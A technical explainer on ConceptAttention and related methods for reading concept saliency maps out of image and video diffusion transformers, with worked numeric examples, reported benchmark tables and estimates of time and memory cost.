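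One reason for doubt is that attention weights are always positive. When "cat" attends to "sky", it adds some of the value of "sky" to its own output, which would tend to make the two more alike. The learned matrices could still make them repel each other by reversing the direction of that contribution, either in the same layer or in a later one. A simpler explanation may be that in the full version, a concept token attends to itself as well as to the other concepts, so its output contains some of its own value. In the image-only version, its output is a mixture of patch values only, so two concepts that attend to similar patches end up with similar outputs.

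The running example shows the two effects separately. The last column gives the cosine similarity of the two output vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

| What each concept attends to | Output for "cat" | Output for "sky" | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | (0.66, 1.34) | (1.34, 0.66) | 0.79 |
| Image and itself | (0.86, 2.30) | (2.87, 0.28) | 0.44 |
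| Image and all concepts | (1.24, 2.01) | (2.64, 0.61) | 0.70 |

In this example, the full version separates the concepts better than the image-only version, as the hypothesis predicts. But all of the improvement comes from each concept attending to itself, and attending to the other concept undoes much of it. The 9-point gain could therefore arise without any repulsion, although made-up numbers in two dimensions can't show what happens in Flux, where the vectors have 3,072 entries and pass through many layers.

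A fifth version of the method, in which each concept attends to the image and itself but not to the other concepts, would help show where the gain comes from. A score close to 71 percent would mean that it comes from each concept attending to itself, while a score close to 62 percent would mean that it depends on the other concepts. Even the lower score wouldn't prove that concepts repel one another. The layers were trained on text tokens that always had other text to attend to, so concept tokens might work better when they have other concepts to attend to.

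The answer matters when choosing which concepts to list. In the full version, adding "fox" to a list that contains "dog" changes the output vector for "dog" before scoring, and the change carries over into later layers. A similar word on the list might sharpen the map for "dog" if concepts repel one another, or blur it if they mainly blend. If they mainly blend, it would be better to block attention between different concepts while letting each attend to itself.

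## Scoring each patch against each concept

After a dual-stream layer has run, ConceptAttention has one attention output vector for every patch and one for every concept. Helbling and colleagues score a patch for a concept by taking the dot product of the two vectors. They then apply softmax across the concepts at each patch and average the results over layers. If the rows of o_x are the patches' output vectors and the rows of o_c are the concepts', the map from one layer is

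φ = softmax(o_x o_cᵀ)

The product has a row for each patch and a column for each concept, and the softmax runs along the rows, so the scores at each patch add up to 1 over the listed concepts. The softmax inside the attention layer instead normalizes each concept's weights over patches and other concepts.

In code, with the `ox` and `oc` that each layer returned:

```
def saliency(outputs):                   # (ox, oc) from each layer used
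    maps = []
    for ox, oc in outputs:
        scores = ox @ transpose(oc)      # patches × concepts
        maps.append(softmax(scores))     # across concepts, at each patch
    return average(maps)
```

Suppose three patches have the output vectors (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), and the concepts "cat" and "sky" have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| Patch | Dot products with "cat" and "sky" | Score for "cat" | Score for "sky" |
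|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 and 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0, 2) | 0 and 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

For the first patch, the score for "cat" is e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88. This means the patch's dot product with "cat" is 2 larger than its dot product with "sky". It doesn't mean the patch is 88 percent cat, or that there is an 88 percent chance a cat is there.

### What the softmax changes

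With two concepts, the score for "cat" depends only on the difference between the two dot products, which is the dot product of the patch with the single vector o_cat − o_sky. Anything the two concepts have in common cancels out. Akarken and colleagues, who use the same score to guide depth estimation, query "near" and "far", so their maps depend on what distinguishes the two words. (They pass the maps to a trained decoder along with many other features, so their results don't show how accurate the maps are alone.)

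The cancellation can change which patches rank highest. If the example had a fourth patch with the output vector (3, 5), its dot product with "cat" would be 3, higher than that of any other patch, because the vector is long. Without the softmax, this patch would rank highest for "cat". But its dot product with "sky" would be 5, so the softmax would lower its score for "cat" to 0.12.

A softmax over a single concept gives 1 at every patch, so the target must always be scored alongside at least one other concept. In photographs of one object, the background concepts are used for this. The target's score then depends on which other concepts are included. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) breaks down this dependence by rescoring with subsets of the concepts.

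A concept vector's length still affects the scores after the softmax. If the vector for "sky" were (0, 3) instead of (0, 1), the middle patch would have dot products of 1 and 3, and its score for "cat" would fall from 0.50 to 0.12, even though neither the patch nor the direction of either concept had changed. Helbling and colleagues describe the operation as a linear projection, but their formula does not divide by the length of the concept vector, as a projection onto its direction would. If one concept scores highest almost everywhere, a user could check whether its output vector is unusually long and try cosine similarity, which ignores length.

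The scores also depend on the lengths of the vectors. The formula doesn't divide dot products by √d, as attention does, and Flux's output vectors have 3,072 entries, so the dot products could be large. If every vector in the example were three times as long, the dot products would be nine times as large, and the first patch's score for "cat" would rise from 0.88 to more than 0.9999999. At that scale, a layer's map is nearly black and white, and the average over layers is close to the fraction of layers in which each concept scores highest.

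Averaging after the softmax at least keeps one layer with long vectors from dominating the result. Suppose a patch's dot product with "cat" is 10 higher than with "sky" in one layer and 2 lower in another. The softmax scores for "cat" are then about 1.00 and 0.12, which average to 0.56. Averaging the dot products first would give "cat" a lead of 4 and a score of 0.98. Helbling and colleagues averaged over the last ten dual-stream layers in their main tests, and that choice of layers needs its own justification.

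### From scores to a mask

When a photograph has one labelled object, Helbling and colleagues turn the scores into a mask by setting the cut-off at the map's mean. When a photograph has several, they label each patch with its highest-scoring concept.

In the three-patch example, the mean score for "cat" is 0.50. The first patch scores above the mean, the third scores below it, and the middle patch scores exactly 0.50, so a rule that requires a score above the mean leaves the middle patch out. Choosing the highest-scoring concept labels the first patch "cat" and the third "sky", but gives no single label for the middle patch because the two concepts tie. Exact ties should be rare in a real model, but patches on the edge of an object will often be close to a tie.

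The rules can disagree badly when an object is very small or very large. Suppose a cat covers 4 patches out of 100 and scores 0.9 there, while the other patches score about 0.1. The mean is 0.132, so a background patch with a score of 0.14 counts as cat, even though another concept scores much higher there. If the cat fills the picture and every patch scores between 0.85 and 0.95, the mean rule leaves out every patch below the average, perhaps half the animal. Taking the highest-scoring concept gets both pictures right, but it assigns every patch one of the listed names, even when none of them fits.

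The mean rule also gives the same mask if one multiplies all of a map's scores by the same positive number or adds a constant to them. The rule is therefore convenient for comparing methods whose scores have different scales, though its cut-off may suit some methods better than others.

Names that take more than one token need a rule for combining the tokens' scores. Helbling and colleagues avoided the problem by shortening the names, whereas *Seg4Diff* averages the maps of a name's tokens. Averaging may be a poor choice after a softmax over concepts, because the softmax divides the score among the name's tokens. If "polar" and "bear" each score 0.3 at a patch and "snow" scores 0.4, the average for "polar bear" is 0.3 and the patch is labeled "snow". Adding the two scores gives 0.6, which better reflects the name's share of the total. But adding favors long names if some of their tokens match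 almost anything.

### Why outputs can disagree with query-key weights

A query-key map compares the query of "cat" with each patch's key. Output vectors are computed later, after both the patch and the concept have collected values from other tokens.

Let a_i be the weight that a patch puts on vector i, and b_j the weight that a concept puts on vector j. Their output vectors are then

o_x = Σ_i a_i v_i and o_c = Σ_j b_j v_j

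where i runs over the patches and prompt tokens, and j over the patches and concept tokens. Multiplying out the dot product gives

o_x · o_c = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (v_i · v_j)

The weights a_i add up to 1, as do the weights b_j, so the score is a weighted average of the dot products between all pairs of value vectors. For a Flux image with 4,096 patches, 512 prompt positions and four concepts, there are about 19 million pairs in each head. The program computes the two output vectors first, so it never has to list the pairs. The outputs of the heads are joined end to end, so the full score is the sum of this expression over the 24 heads. Heads with longer value vectors tend to count for more, unlike in a plain average of attention maps.

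A patch scores high against a concept when the two collect similar values, even if those values come from different places. For example, a picture might have three patches, showing a cat's face, its flank and the sky. The face and flank each have the value (2, 0), and the sky has (0, 2). For simplicity, we ignore the words and assume each patch attends only to itself. If "cat" puts 0.90 of its attention weight on the face, which is distinctive, and 0.05 on each of the other patches, its output vector is (1.9, 0.1).

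| Patch | Attention weight from "cat" | Dot product of output vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.90 | 3.8 |
| Flank | 0.05 | 3.8 |
| Sky | 0.05 | 0.2 |

When patches are scored by attention weights, the cat's face scores high, but its flank scores about the same as the sky. The output vectors give the whole cat the same score because the flank and the face have similar value vectors.

The equation is exact, but interpreting it as "the patch and the concept gather similar content" assumes that value vectors with a high dot product represent similar things in the picture. The model never computes that dot product. It passes each output vector through an output projection, with one matrix for patches and another for text, and later layers receive only the result. A difference between two values could therefore affect the score even if the output projection removes it.

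Zhang and Zhang provide some indirect support for the interpretation. They measured attention among patches in images with two or three similar-looking objects. On the 64×64 grid, the average weight between neighbouring patches was about 250 times the average between patches more than 16 positions apart, so patches collect values mostly from nearby. They then compared pairs of patches both by the pattern of their attention weights and by their output vectors.

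| Pair of patches | Similarity of attention weights (%) | Similarity of output vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same object | 21.83 | 79.40 |
| Different but similar-looking objects | 4.65 | 67.27 |
| Object and background | 1.13 | 41.80 |

Two patches on the same object usually attend to rather different places yet end up with similar output vectors, as the face and the flank do in the example. The middle row shows that patches on two different objects that look alike have almost equally similar outputs, so "similar content" cannot mean "the same object". The evidence is indirect because Zhang and Zhang compared patches with other patches, not with concepts, and left out the values that patches collect from the prompt.

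Those values can make up much of the score. If the prompt contains "cat", a patch's output includes some of the value of the prompt token "cat", and the concept's output includes some of its own value, which is probably similar. In the earlier example, the fur patch's output vector in the joint attention is (1.00, 2.56), and its dot product with the concept "cat" is 6.39. More than half of that, 0.735 × 0.505 × 10 = 3.71, comes from the pair of prompt token and concept token, where 0.735 is the fur patch's image-to-text weight on "cat". Output scores therefore partly contain the attention weights they are meant to improve on, at least for concepts that the prompt names.

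### Comparing the three spaces

Helbling and colleagues directly tested which vectors to compare. Using FLUX.1-schnell on ImageNet-Segmentation, they scored patches by comparing queries with keys, values with values, and outputs with outputs, each with and without the softmax over concepts. All figures are percentages.

| Vectors compared | Softmax | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | Mean average precision |
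|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key | No | 66.59 | 49.91 | 73.17 |
| Query and key | Yes | 74.92 | 59.90 | 87.23 |
| Values | No | 45.93 | 29.81 | 65.79 |
| Values | Yes | 45.78 | 29.68 | 39.61 |
| Outputs | No | 78.75 | 64.95 | 88.39 |
| Outputs | Yes | 83.07 | 71.04 | 90.45 |

The model, the photographs and the cut-off rule stay the same, so the differences come from the vectors and the softmax. Output vectors beat query-key scores by 15 points of mIoU without the softmax and by 11 with it. Output vectors without the softmax also beat query-key scores with it, so the softmax can't account for the whole advantage of ConceptAttention. It does add 6 points of mIoU to output vectors, which is a substantial gain, though Helbling and colleagues call the effect slight.

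With the softmax, output vectors lead query-key maps by only 3 points in mean average precision, which needs no cut-off. Query-key maps therefore rank the patches nearly as well, and much of the 11-point gap in mIoU may arise because the mean is a worse cut-off for them. With a better cut-off, chosen for example from a few outlined images, the mIoU gap might be smaller.

The gap was wider on PascalVOC photographs with several labelled classes, where each patch was labelled with its highest-scoring concept. Output vectors reached an mIoU of 51.39 percent, compared with 27.04 percent for Flux's cross-attention maps. This test used no mean cut-off, so the cut-off can't be the only reason for the output vectors' advantage. Comparing scores between concepts is a harder test than ranking patches for one concept, because the concepts' scores have to be on a comparable scale.

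Comparing the value vectors of patches and concepts directly seems almost useless. Pixel accuracy is below chance, and the softmax makes the ranking much worse. Patches and concepts get their values from separate image and text projections, and nothing in the attention operation requires these projections to give a picture of a cat and the word "cat" similar vectors.

This narrows down which pairs in the double sum could make the output scores work. Pairs of a patch value and a text value probably contribute little useful information. The remaining pairs combine two patch values, or a prompt value and a concept value, and both values in each pair come from the same projection. Pairs of patch values exist only if the concept tokens attend to the image, which fits the earlier finding that mIoU falls to about 35 percent when they don't. But concept tokens that don't attend to the image also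 receive no information about it in any layer, so the drop can't be attributed specifically to the missing patch values at scoring.

There is also some doubt about what the query-key rows represent. Helbling and colleagues' formula for cross-attention maps uses the queries of prompt tokens, but their description of the comparison refers to concept vectors. The figures with the softmax are identical to those for their raw cross-attention baseline. If that baseline used prompt tokens, the comparison changed the tokens as well as the space. Either way, it omits the image-to-text direction, which gave *Seg4Diff* fuller maps.

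Zhang and Zhang's tests on Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 include both alternatives. The table gives their results on ImageNet-Segmentation in percent.

| Method | SD3, mIoU | SD3, mean average precision | SD3.5, mIoU | SD3.5, mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cross-attention | 67.92 | 86.79 | 61.97 | 89.37 |
| *Seg4Diff* (image-to-text weights) | 69.68 | 83.84 | 66.01 | 83.29 |
| ConceptAttention (output vectors) | 68.75 | 85.52 | 72.04 | 88.48 |

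On Stable Diffusion 3.5, output vectors beat raw cross-attention by 10 points of mIoU, close to the gap in Flux. On Stable Diffusion 3, the lead is less than 1 point, and *Seg4Diff* does slightly better than both. Raw cross-attention has the highest mean average precision on both models. The 88.48 for ConceptAttention on Stable Diffusion 3.5 may be a copying error, because the pair 72.04 and 88.48 also appears in Zhang and Zhang's results for a different model and dataset. The mIoU of 72.04 is probably right, because they report it again in a separate experiment.

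Output vectors are therefore a good default for Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, but they don't give better maps in every multi-modal transformer. The softmax seems to matter more consistently. Zhang and Zhang found that ConceptAttention scored about 59 percent on both Stable Diffusion models without the softmax, compared with 69 and 72 percent with the softmax and background concepts.

None of these results explains why output vectors do better where they do. Position may be the reason, since Flux's rotation affects queries and keys but not values, so two patches with the same content can get different query-key scores because of where they are. But Stable Diffusion 3.5 does not use this rotation and still has a 10-point gap. The gap nearly disappears in Stable Diffusion 3, even though *Seg4Diff* found that its queries and keys group largely by position in most layers.

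Another possible explanation is smoothing. Each patch's output is an average over the places it attends to, mostly its neighbours, and averaging could fill holes in a map regardless of what the values contain. An experiment could separate the two explanations by replacing the score with Σ_i a_i b_i, summed over patches, which keeps the attention weights but removes the values. This is the same as smoothing the concept's cross-attention map with the attention among patches. In the example with the cat's face and flank, each patch attends only to itself, so the map would not change and the flank would still score no higher than the sky. If the new score closed most of the 11-point gap in Flux, smoothing would be the better explanation. If the gap remained, the case for the similarity of the values would be much stronger.

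## Choosing the model, the layers and the noise level

A map of how a model drew a particular image has to come from that model. A photograph can go through any model, so the user has to choose one. The model limits which layers can carry concept tokens, and settings that work well in one model may work badly in another.

### Models that can carry concept tokens

Most of the evidence for ConceptAttention comes from FLUX.1-schnell. Helbling and colleagues also used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo and the video generator CogVideoX. Zhang and Zhang ran the method on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and 3.5 Large. The table gives ConceptAttention's mIoU in percent on ImageNet-Segmentation and on PascalVOC photographs with a single labelled class.

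| Model | Tested by | ImageNet-Segmentation | PascalVOC, one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | Helbling and colleagues | 71.04 | 76.45 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Zhang and Zhang | 68.75 | 72.04 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Zhang and Zhang | 72.04 | 71.56 |

The method clearly transfers, but we can't tell from these scores which model gives the best maps, because the two groups' set-ups differ too much. On ImageNet-Segmentation, DAAM with Stable Diffusion 2 scored 47.62 percent in Helbling and colleagues' tests and 72.09 percent in Zhang and Zhang's. This 24-point gap, for the same method and model, is far larger than any in the table.

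Esser and colleagues built Stable Diffusion 3's prompt sequence by joining vectors from CLIP to vectors from T5, so every word appears in it twice. The inspector has to start a concept token from one version or the other, or run both and combine the maps, a choice that Flux does not require.

A U-Net can't update concept tokens, because its cross-attention layers have key and value matrices for words but no query matrix, output projection or feed-forward network for them. An inspector can still query new words with OVAM, but can't score patches by comparing output vectors.

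This limitation may matter less than one would expect. In Zhang and Zhang's tests on ImageNet-Segmentation, DAAM with Stable Diffusion 2 scored about the same (72.09 percent) as ConceptAttention with Stable Diffusion 3.5 (72.04 percent). But on the PascalVOC photographs, DAAM scored 63.29 percent, below ConceptAttention's 71.56 percent.

Generators newer than Flux.1 raise a different problem. FLUX.2 has 32 billion parameters and takes its prompt vectors from a 24-billion-parameter language model that also accepts images. A chat template wraps the prompt in fixed instructions and role markers. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) measured where the patches' attention goes over 553 test prompts. The 33 template tokens received 22 percent of the attention, while the content words, about eight per prompt, together received 1.6 percent. The paper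 reports that 92 percent of the attention to text went to the template.

A map of a prompt word in FLUX.2 therefore depends on a very small share of the weights, and an average over all tokens would mostly show the template. Concept tokens avoid that problem but still need a starting vector. Language models usually process text from left to right, so the vector for "cat" depends on the template text before it. Encoding "cat" inside the same template and keeping only its vector is probably the closest match to what FLUX.2 received in training. But the concept token would then have no template tokens to attend to, unlike every prompt token, and the effect of that is hard to guess. The main 2026 ports of concept tokens were to Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 and to video generators, so they don't show how much this matters in FLUX.2.

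Plain attention weights are easier to carry over. *RegionRoute* (2026) takes the image-to-text weights for phrases such as "pixel-art style" from Flux.1 Kontext, an image-editing version of Flux, and averages them over heads and layers to produce maps. However, it uses these maps for training, comparing them with the outline of the object that should receive the style.

### Layers

Helbling and colleagues scored the dual-stream layers of Flux one at a time on ImageNet-Segmentation. As the researchers had expected, deeper layers did better on pixel accuracy, mIoU and mean average precision. Averaging all the layers did better than using any single one.

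The main tests nevertheless use only the last ten layers. The experiment compared single layers with the full set but did not compare the last ten with the full set, so the choice of ten rests on the general trend. The dual-stream layers come first in Flux, so even the deepest of them is only a third of the way through the network.

Helbling and colleagues call these the last 10 of 18 layers, but there are 19, numbered 0 to 18, so the last ten are layers 9 to 18. Counting from a total of 18 would give layers 8 to 17, which adds layer 8 and drops layer 18. The 18 in their text may be the highest layer number, since the controls in their online demo include a range from 0 to 18. The two sets share nine of their ten layers, so the effect on a map should be small.

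Late layers are not always the best choice. The best layers *Seg4Diff* found in Flux were also late, but its best layer in Stable Diffusion 3 was in the middle of the network. Averaging ten dual-stream layers is impossible in FLUX.2, because its released configuration has only 8, along with 48 single-stream layers.

Much less is known about single-stream layers. A concept token could in principle pass through them with the same one-way attention. Comparing value vectors directly failed in the dual-stream layers, but it might work in single-stream layers because they use one matrix to compute both text and image values. No one has published scores for either approach.

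*What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026), a study of how to suppress risky content, measured the plain attention weights from patches to the word "nude" in all 57 layers of FLUX.1-dev, which have 1,368 heads in total. A few heads had high weights and most were near zero. Suppressing the least sensitive 99 percent of heads still left an unsafe image, so about 14 heads were enough to produce the content. Averaging whole layers would dilute those few heads, as it did in Infinity-8B.

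It would help to find good layers in a new model without testing each one on outlined images. *I'm a Map! Interpretable Motion-Attentive Maps* (Jun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) ranks the layers of video generators by a property of the attention weights alone. Each row of weights can serve as the probabilities for one step of a random walk from token to token. The largest eigenvalue of such a matrix is always 1, and the second-largest, λ₂, is high when the walk is slow to leave the region where it started.

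If two patches each put a weight of 0.9 on themselves and 0.1 on the other, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.8. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.2. A high second eigenvalue, λ₂, can therefore indicate that the patches form separate groups, such as an object and its background.

The supplement to *I'm a Map! Interpretable Motion-Attentive Maps* (2026) tests this on CogVideoX-5B, averaging λ₂ over the heads of each layer. A language model rated the resulting maps from 0 to 1.

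| Layers used | Number of layers | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| All | 42 | 0.47 |
| λ₂ below 0.5 | 17 | 0.30 |
| λ₂ above 0.5 | 25 | 0.53 |
| λ₂ above 0.7 | 21 | 0.62 |
| λ₂ above 0.75 | 14 | 0.62 |
| λ₂ above 0.8 | 7 | 0.65 |

Seven well-chosen layers did better than all 42, so using every layer looks like a poor default, at least in this model. One weakness of the criterion is that λ₂ would be 1 if every patch attended only to itself, even though such a layer would contain no information about objects. It therefore seems sensible to shortlist layers by λ₂ and then look at their maps.

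### Feeding in a photograph

During generation, the noisy image already exists at every step, and the inspector only has to save the output vectors. With a photograph, one has to construct a noisy image first. Helbling and colleagues compress the photograph with the model's autoencoder, add Gaussian noise and pass the result through Flux. In code, for a single noise level:

```
x0 = encode(photo)                    # compress the photograph
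noise = random_normal(shape_of(x0))
z = (1 - t) * x0 + t * noise          # t = 0.5: half image, half noise
ox, oc = run_network(z, t, prompt, concepts)
```

At t = 0.5, an entry of 0.8 in the compressed photograph and a noise value of −0.4 combine to give 0.2. The program must also give the network the value of t. It can discard the network's prediction because the task doesn't require a new picture.

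The inspector also chooses the prompt. Jun and colleagues had a vision-language model caption each of their videos, while *Seg4Diff* listed the names of the objects. Naming the target probably helps, but the map then depends partly on information the inspector supplied, so comparisons between photographs are fairer if all the prompts follow the same rule.

The noise is random, so two runs on one photograph can give slightly different maps. One can fix the random seed, or average over several noise samples, which takes more runs. Zhang and Zhang instead use inversion, which runs generation backwards, using the model's own predictions to move the photograph step by step towards noise. They read the map at the midpoint. Inversion needs no random noise, and the model should turn the resulting noisy image back into roughly the same photograph, but reaching that image takes several passes through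 the network.

Maps of photographs also show something different from maps read during generation. The content of a photograph is fixed in advance, so its map shows what the model can recognise under the noise. Halfway through generation, parts of the picture may still change. The map describes the image as it stands at that step, so it isn't necessarily wrong if a dog's tail ends up further left in the final picture.

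### Noise level

Helbling and colleagues tested a range of noise levels and found that segmentation scores peaked with a moderate amount of noise, in the middle to later part of the schedule (later steps have less noise). They used step 500 of 1,000, or t = 0.5, for their other experiments. Adding some noise to a clean photograph therefore gives a better map, even though noise destroys information.

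The fall at high noise happens because little of the photograph is left. The fall towards a clean image is more surprising, and Helbling and colleagues say only that adding noise "conforms with the expectations of the models". The reason may be how the models were trained. Esser and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 more often on middle noise levels than on the extremes, so its vectors may be most useful there, and the same could be true of Flux.

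Another possible reason is that the task changes with the noise level. When an image is nearly clean, the network has only fine detail left to correct, and knowing that a patch belongs to a cat adds little to the information in neighbouring patches. At t = 0.5, a single patch is too noisy to interpret alone, so the prompt and the rest of the object are more useful. Measuring whether patches attend more to words and distant patches at middle noise levels than at low ones would test this.

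The noise level at the halfway step depends on how the model spaces its steps. A fast model that makes an image in four evenly spaced steps runs at t = 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, so its third run has the recommended level. Many models space their steps unevenly. For images of 1024×1024 pixels, Esser and colleagues replace t with 3t / (1 + 2t), which turns 0.5 into 0.75. Zhang and Zhang read Stable Diffusion 3 at the midpoint of generation, so if they used that spacing, their images were considerably noisier than Helbling and colleagues'. An inspector should record t as well as the step number.

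The video results also support avoiding the noisiest steps. *I'm a Map! Interpretable Motion-Attentive Maps* reports that, in a 50-step run of CogVideoX-5B, maps from steps 0 and 5 contained watermark-like shapes that did not appear in the video. The maps remained unclear until about step 15 and then changed little, and any single later step gave a usable map. They showed no marked decline towards the end, but these were example maps judged by eye, which would not reveal a loss of a few points of mIoU.

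Early maps can still show an image's composition. *Attention of a Kiss* (2025) read cross-attention maps from Wan, another video generator, at step 2 of 15. The decoded video still looked like noise, but the map already showed the layout of the final picture. Early steps might therefore be useful for studying how a model forms an image's layout, even though they would be discarded when outlining an object.

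### Motion in video

Video generators such as CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo process patches from all frames together, and their dual-stream layers can handle concept tokens much as Flux's can. Helbling and colleagues averaged their CogVideoX maps over frames. That may be enough for "cat", but a word such as "jumping" applies only to some frames, and the averaged map doesn't show which.

Jun and colleagues make a separate map for each frame with a method they call GramCol. It runs concept tokens through the layers as before, but uses them only to find one patch per frame:

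1. In each head, take the dot product of the concept's key with the query of every patch in the frame, and pick the patch with the highest result.
2. Score the patches by the dot product of their attention output vectors with the output vector of the chosen patch.
3. Average the scores over the selected heads, layers and generation steps.

In the earlier example of three patches with output vectors (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), suppose "cat" matches the first patch best. The scores are then 4, 2 and 0. GramCol is named after the Gram matrix, which contains the dot products of all pairs of patch vectors, because it uses one column of that matrix.

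GramCol depends on the chosen patch lying on the correct object. Jun and colleagues found that the best-matching patch did so 95.4 percent of the time in a video segmentation dataset, even where the full query-key map was unclear. Once the patch is chosen, GramCol compares patches only with other patches, which avoids the mismatch between text and image vectors. It also needs no softmax over concepts, so it can be run with a single concept, and a patch can score high for both "leg" and "walking".

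To locate motion, they also select heads. They reason that a head which represents movement should produce different vectors in different frames. For each head, they treat the patches of each frame as a cluster and compute the Calinski–Harabasz index, which divides the spread between clusters by the spread within them. For P patches in F frames,

CHI = [B / (F − 1)] / [W / (P − F)]

where B is the sum of squared distances from each patch's frame average to the overall average, and W is the sum of squared distances from each patch to its frame average. Suppose two frames have two patches each, with the single values 0 and 2 in one frame and 10 and 12 in the other. Then B = 100, W = 4 and the index is 50. If the second frame has the values 1 and 3 instead, B falls to 1 and the index to 0.5.

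Jun and colleagues keep the five heads with the highest index in each layer and call the resulting map an interpretable motion-attentive map, or IMAP. Across 1,500 sampled maps, the index had a correlation of 0.60 with the quality of the motion map, which makes it a useful but far from perfect guide. Frames can also differ because the camera moves, and Jun and colleagues removed such clips from their test.

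The test used 504 clips of 49 frames, with 150 different motion words. OpenAI's o3-pro model rated the maps on five criteria, including whether they marked the right place and the right time. The table gives the average ratings.

| Model | Cross-attention | ConceptAttention | IMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanVideo | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| CogVideoX-2B | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

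ConceptAttention's ratings for HunyuanVideo and CogVideoX-2B are identical on all five criteria, which suggests a copying error in one of the rows. The CogVideoX-5B results are the most informative because Jun and colleagues also tested the parts of their method separately on that model. GramCol with all layers and heads scored 0.41, compared with 0.37 for ConceptAttention without its softmax and 0.45 with it. Choosing layers by λ₂ raised GramCol's score to 0.46, choosing motion heads raised it to 0.47, and doing both raised it to 0.62. Most of the advantage over ConceptAttention therefore comes from selecting layers and heads, and ConceptAttention might improve with the same selection.

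Marking the right time remained harder than marking the right place. On CogVideoX-5B, IMAP scored 0.68 for place and 0.48 for time, both well above ConceptAttention's 0.50 and 0.32.

For ordinary objects, Jun and colleagues could use human labels instead of a language model's ratings. On 343 videos with 124 classes, GramCol reached an mIoU of 28.9 percent with CogVideoX-5B, compared with 25.0 for ConceptAttention and 16.8 for cross-attention. ConceptAttention's labels were more consistent between frames, scoring 80.4 percent over eight frames against 75.2 for GramCol. GramCol picks a new patch in every frame, and a different choice can change the whole map.

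## The cost in time and memory

Helbling and colleagues write that ConceptAttention has "minimal impact on model latency and memory footprint", but give no timing or memory figures. Two papers that build on the method, one by Zhang and Zhang and one by Baniecki and colleagues, report times only for their own extensions. The sizes of Flux's layers are enough for a good estimate of the added time and memory.

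### What five concepts add

For a 1024×1024 image, Flux processes 4,096 patches and 512 prompt tokens, a total of 4,608 vectors of 3,072 numbers each. Adding five concept tokens increases the number of vectors by 0.11 percent.

The model's own attention computes 4,608² = 21.2 million scores in each of its 24 heads. The method compares each concept's query with the keys of 4,096 image patches and five concepts, so the five concepts add 5 × 4,101 = 20,505 scores per head, or 0.10 percent. Fifty concepts would add about 1 percent.

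Attention is the smaller part of a layer's computation. Each vector also passes through the query, key, value and output projections and the feed-forward network, which widens it fourfold and narrows it again. The matrices for these steps have 12 × 3,072² = 113 million weights in each of the two streams, and each vector needs one multiplication per weight in its stream. The table gives the number of multiplications in one dual-stream layer, in billions.

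| Operation | Patches and prompt | Five concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Projections and feed-forward network | 522 | 0.57 |
| Attention | 130 | 0.13 |
| Scoring patches against concepts | none | 0.06 |
| Total | 652 | 0.76 |

The concepts therefore add about 0.12 percent to the computation in a dual-stream layer. The 38 single-stream layers don't process the concepts, and each takes about as much computation as a dual-stream layer, so the increase over the whole network is about 0.04 percent.

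The method adds no weights, because the concepts use the prompt's matrices. The five concept vectors take 31 kB. A simple program also copies the patches' keys and values to join the concepts' keys and values to them. This copy takes another 50 MB, but the program can release that memory after each layer.

### Why the delay may be larger

A GPU spends time fetching the weights from its main memory as well as multiplying by them. When it processes thousands of vectors, it uses each weight thousands of times per fetch, but with five concept tokens it uses each weight only five times and so spends most of the time fetching.

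At two bytes a number, the text matrices of one layer take up 226 MB. A program that processes the concepts separately from the prompt reads those matrices twice, which adds 4.3 GB of reading over 19 layers. An A100, a data-centre GPU that reads roughly 2 TB a second, takes about 2 milliseconds to read the extra data.

Small operations also have fixed overhead. A GPU runs work as a series of small programs called kernels. Each kernel takes time to launch and usually writes its result to main memory for the next one to read. *GatedFWA* (2025), a paper on efficient attention, lists fewer launches and memory accesses among the benefits of combining several operations in one kernel. Helbling and colleagues' pseudo-code uses separate operations for the concepts' scores, softmax and weighted sum. If the concepts need 30 extra operations per layer at 10 microseconds each, the 19 layers add 5.7 milliseconds.

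*SHIFT* reports 2.40 seconds for a four-step run of FLUX.1-schnell on an A100 while saving internal vectors, or about 600 milliseconds a step. The two delays together would add around 8 milliseconds to each step, or 1.3 percent. That percentage is about 30 times the concepts' share of the multiplications, but few users would notice the delay. The estimate depends on the assumed number of operations, and it could be replaced with a measurement by timing one prompt with and without concept tokens.

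A program can avoid the second reading by joining the concepts to the prompt tokens before the text projections and again before the feed-forward network, and separating them only for attention.

### Storing weights, vectors or maps

Memory use depends much more on what a program saves than on the concept tokens. The table gives the storage needed for one layer at one step and for ten layers over four steps, at two bytes per number.

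| What the program keeps | One layer, one step | Ten layers, four steps |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 1.02 GB | 40.8 GB |
| Image-to-text weights only | 101 MB | 4.0 GB |
| Patches' attention output vectors | 25 MB | 1.0 GB |
| Dot products of patches with five concepts | 41 kB | 1.6 MB |
| Running average of five maps | 41 kB | 41 kB |

The first row is 24 heads × 4,608² weights × 2 bytes, and the third is 4,096 patches × 3,072 numbers × 2 bytes. The gap widens with image size. At 2048×2048 pixels, one layer has 13.7 GB of attention weights but only 101 MB of patch output vectors.

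Helbling and colleagues save the output vectors from every dual-stream layer and compute the maps at the end of generation. The vectors from all 19 layers take 1.9 GB over four steps. FLUX.1-dev, the slower version of Flux, might use 28 steps, which would take 13.4 GB.

ConceptAttention doesn't need this storage. It applies softmax within each layer before averaging, so a program can compute each layer's map immediately, add it to a total and discard the vectors:

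```
total = zeros(patches, concepts)         # 4,096 × 5
count = 0
for each step and layer used:
    total += softmax(ox @ transpose(oc)) # across concepts
    count += 1
saliency = total / count
```

The result is the same apart from rounding. Storing the total in four bytes per number limits the rounding error and takes only 82 kB.

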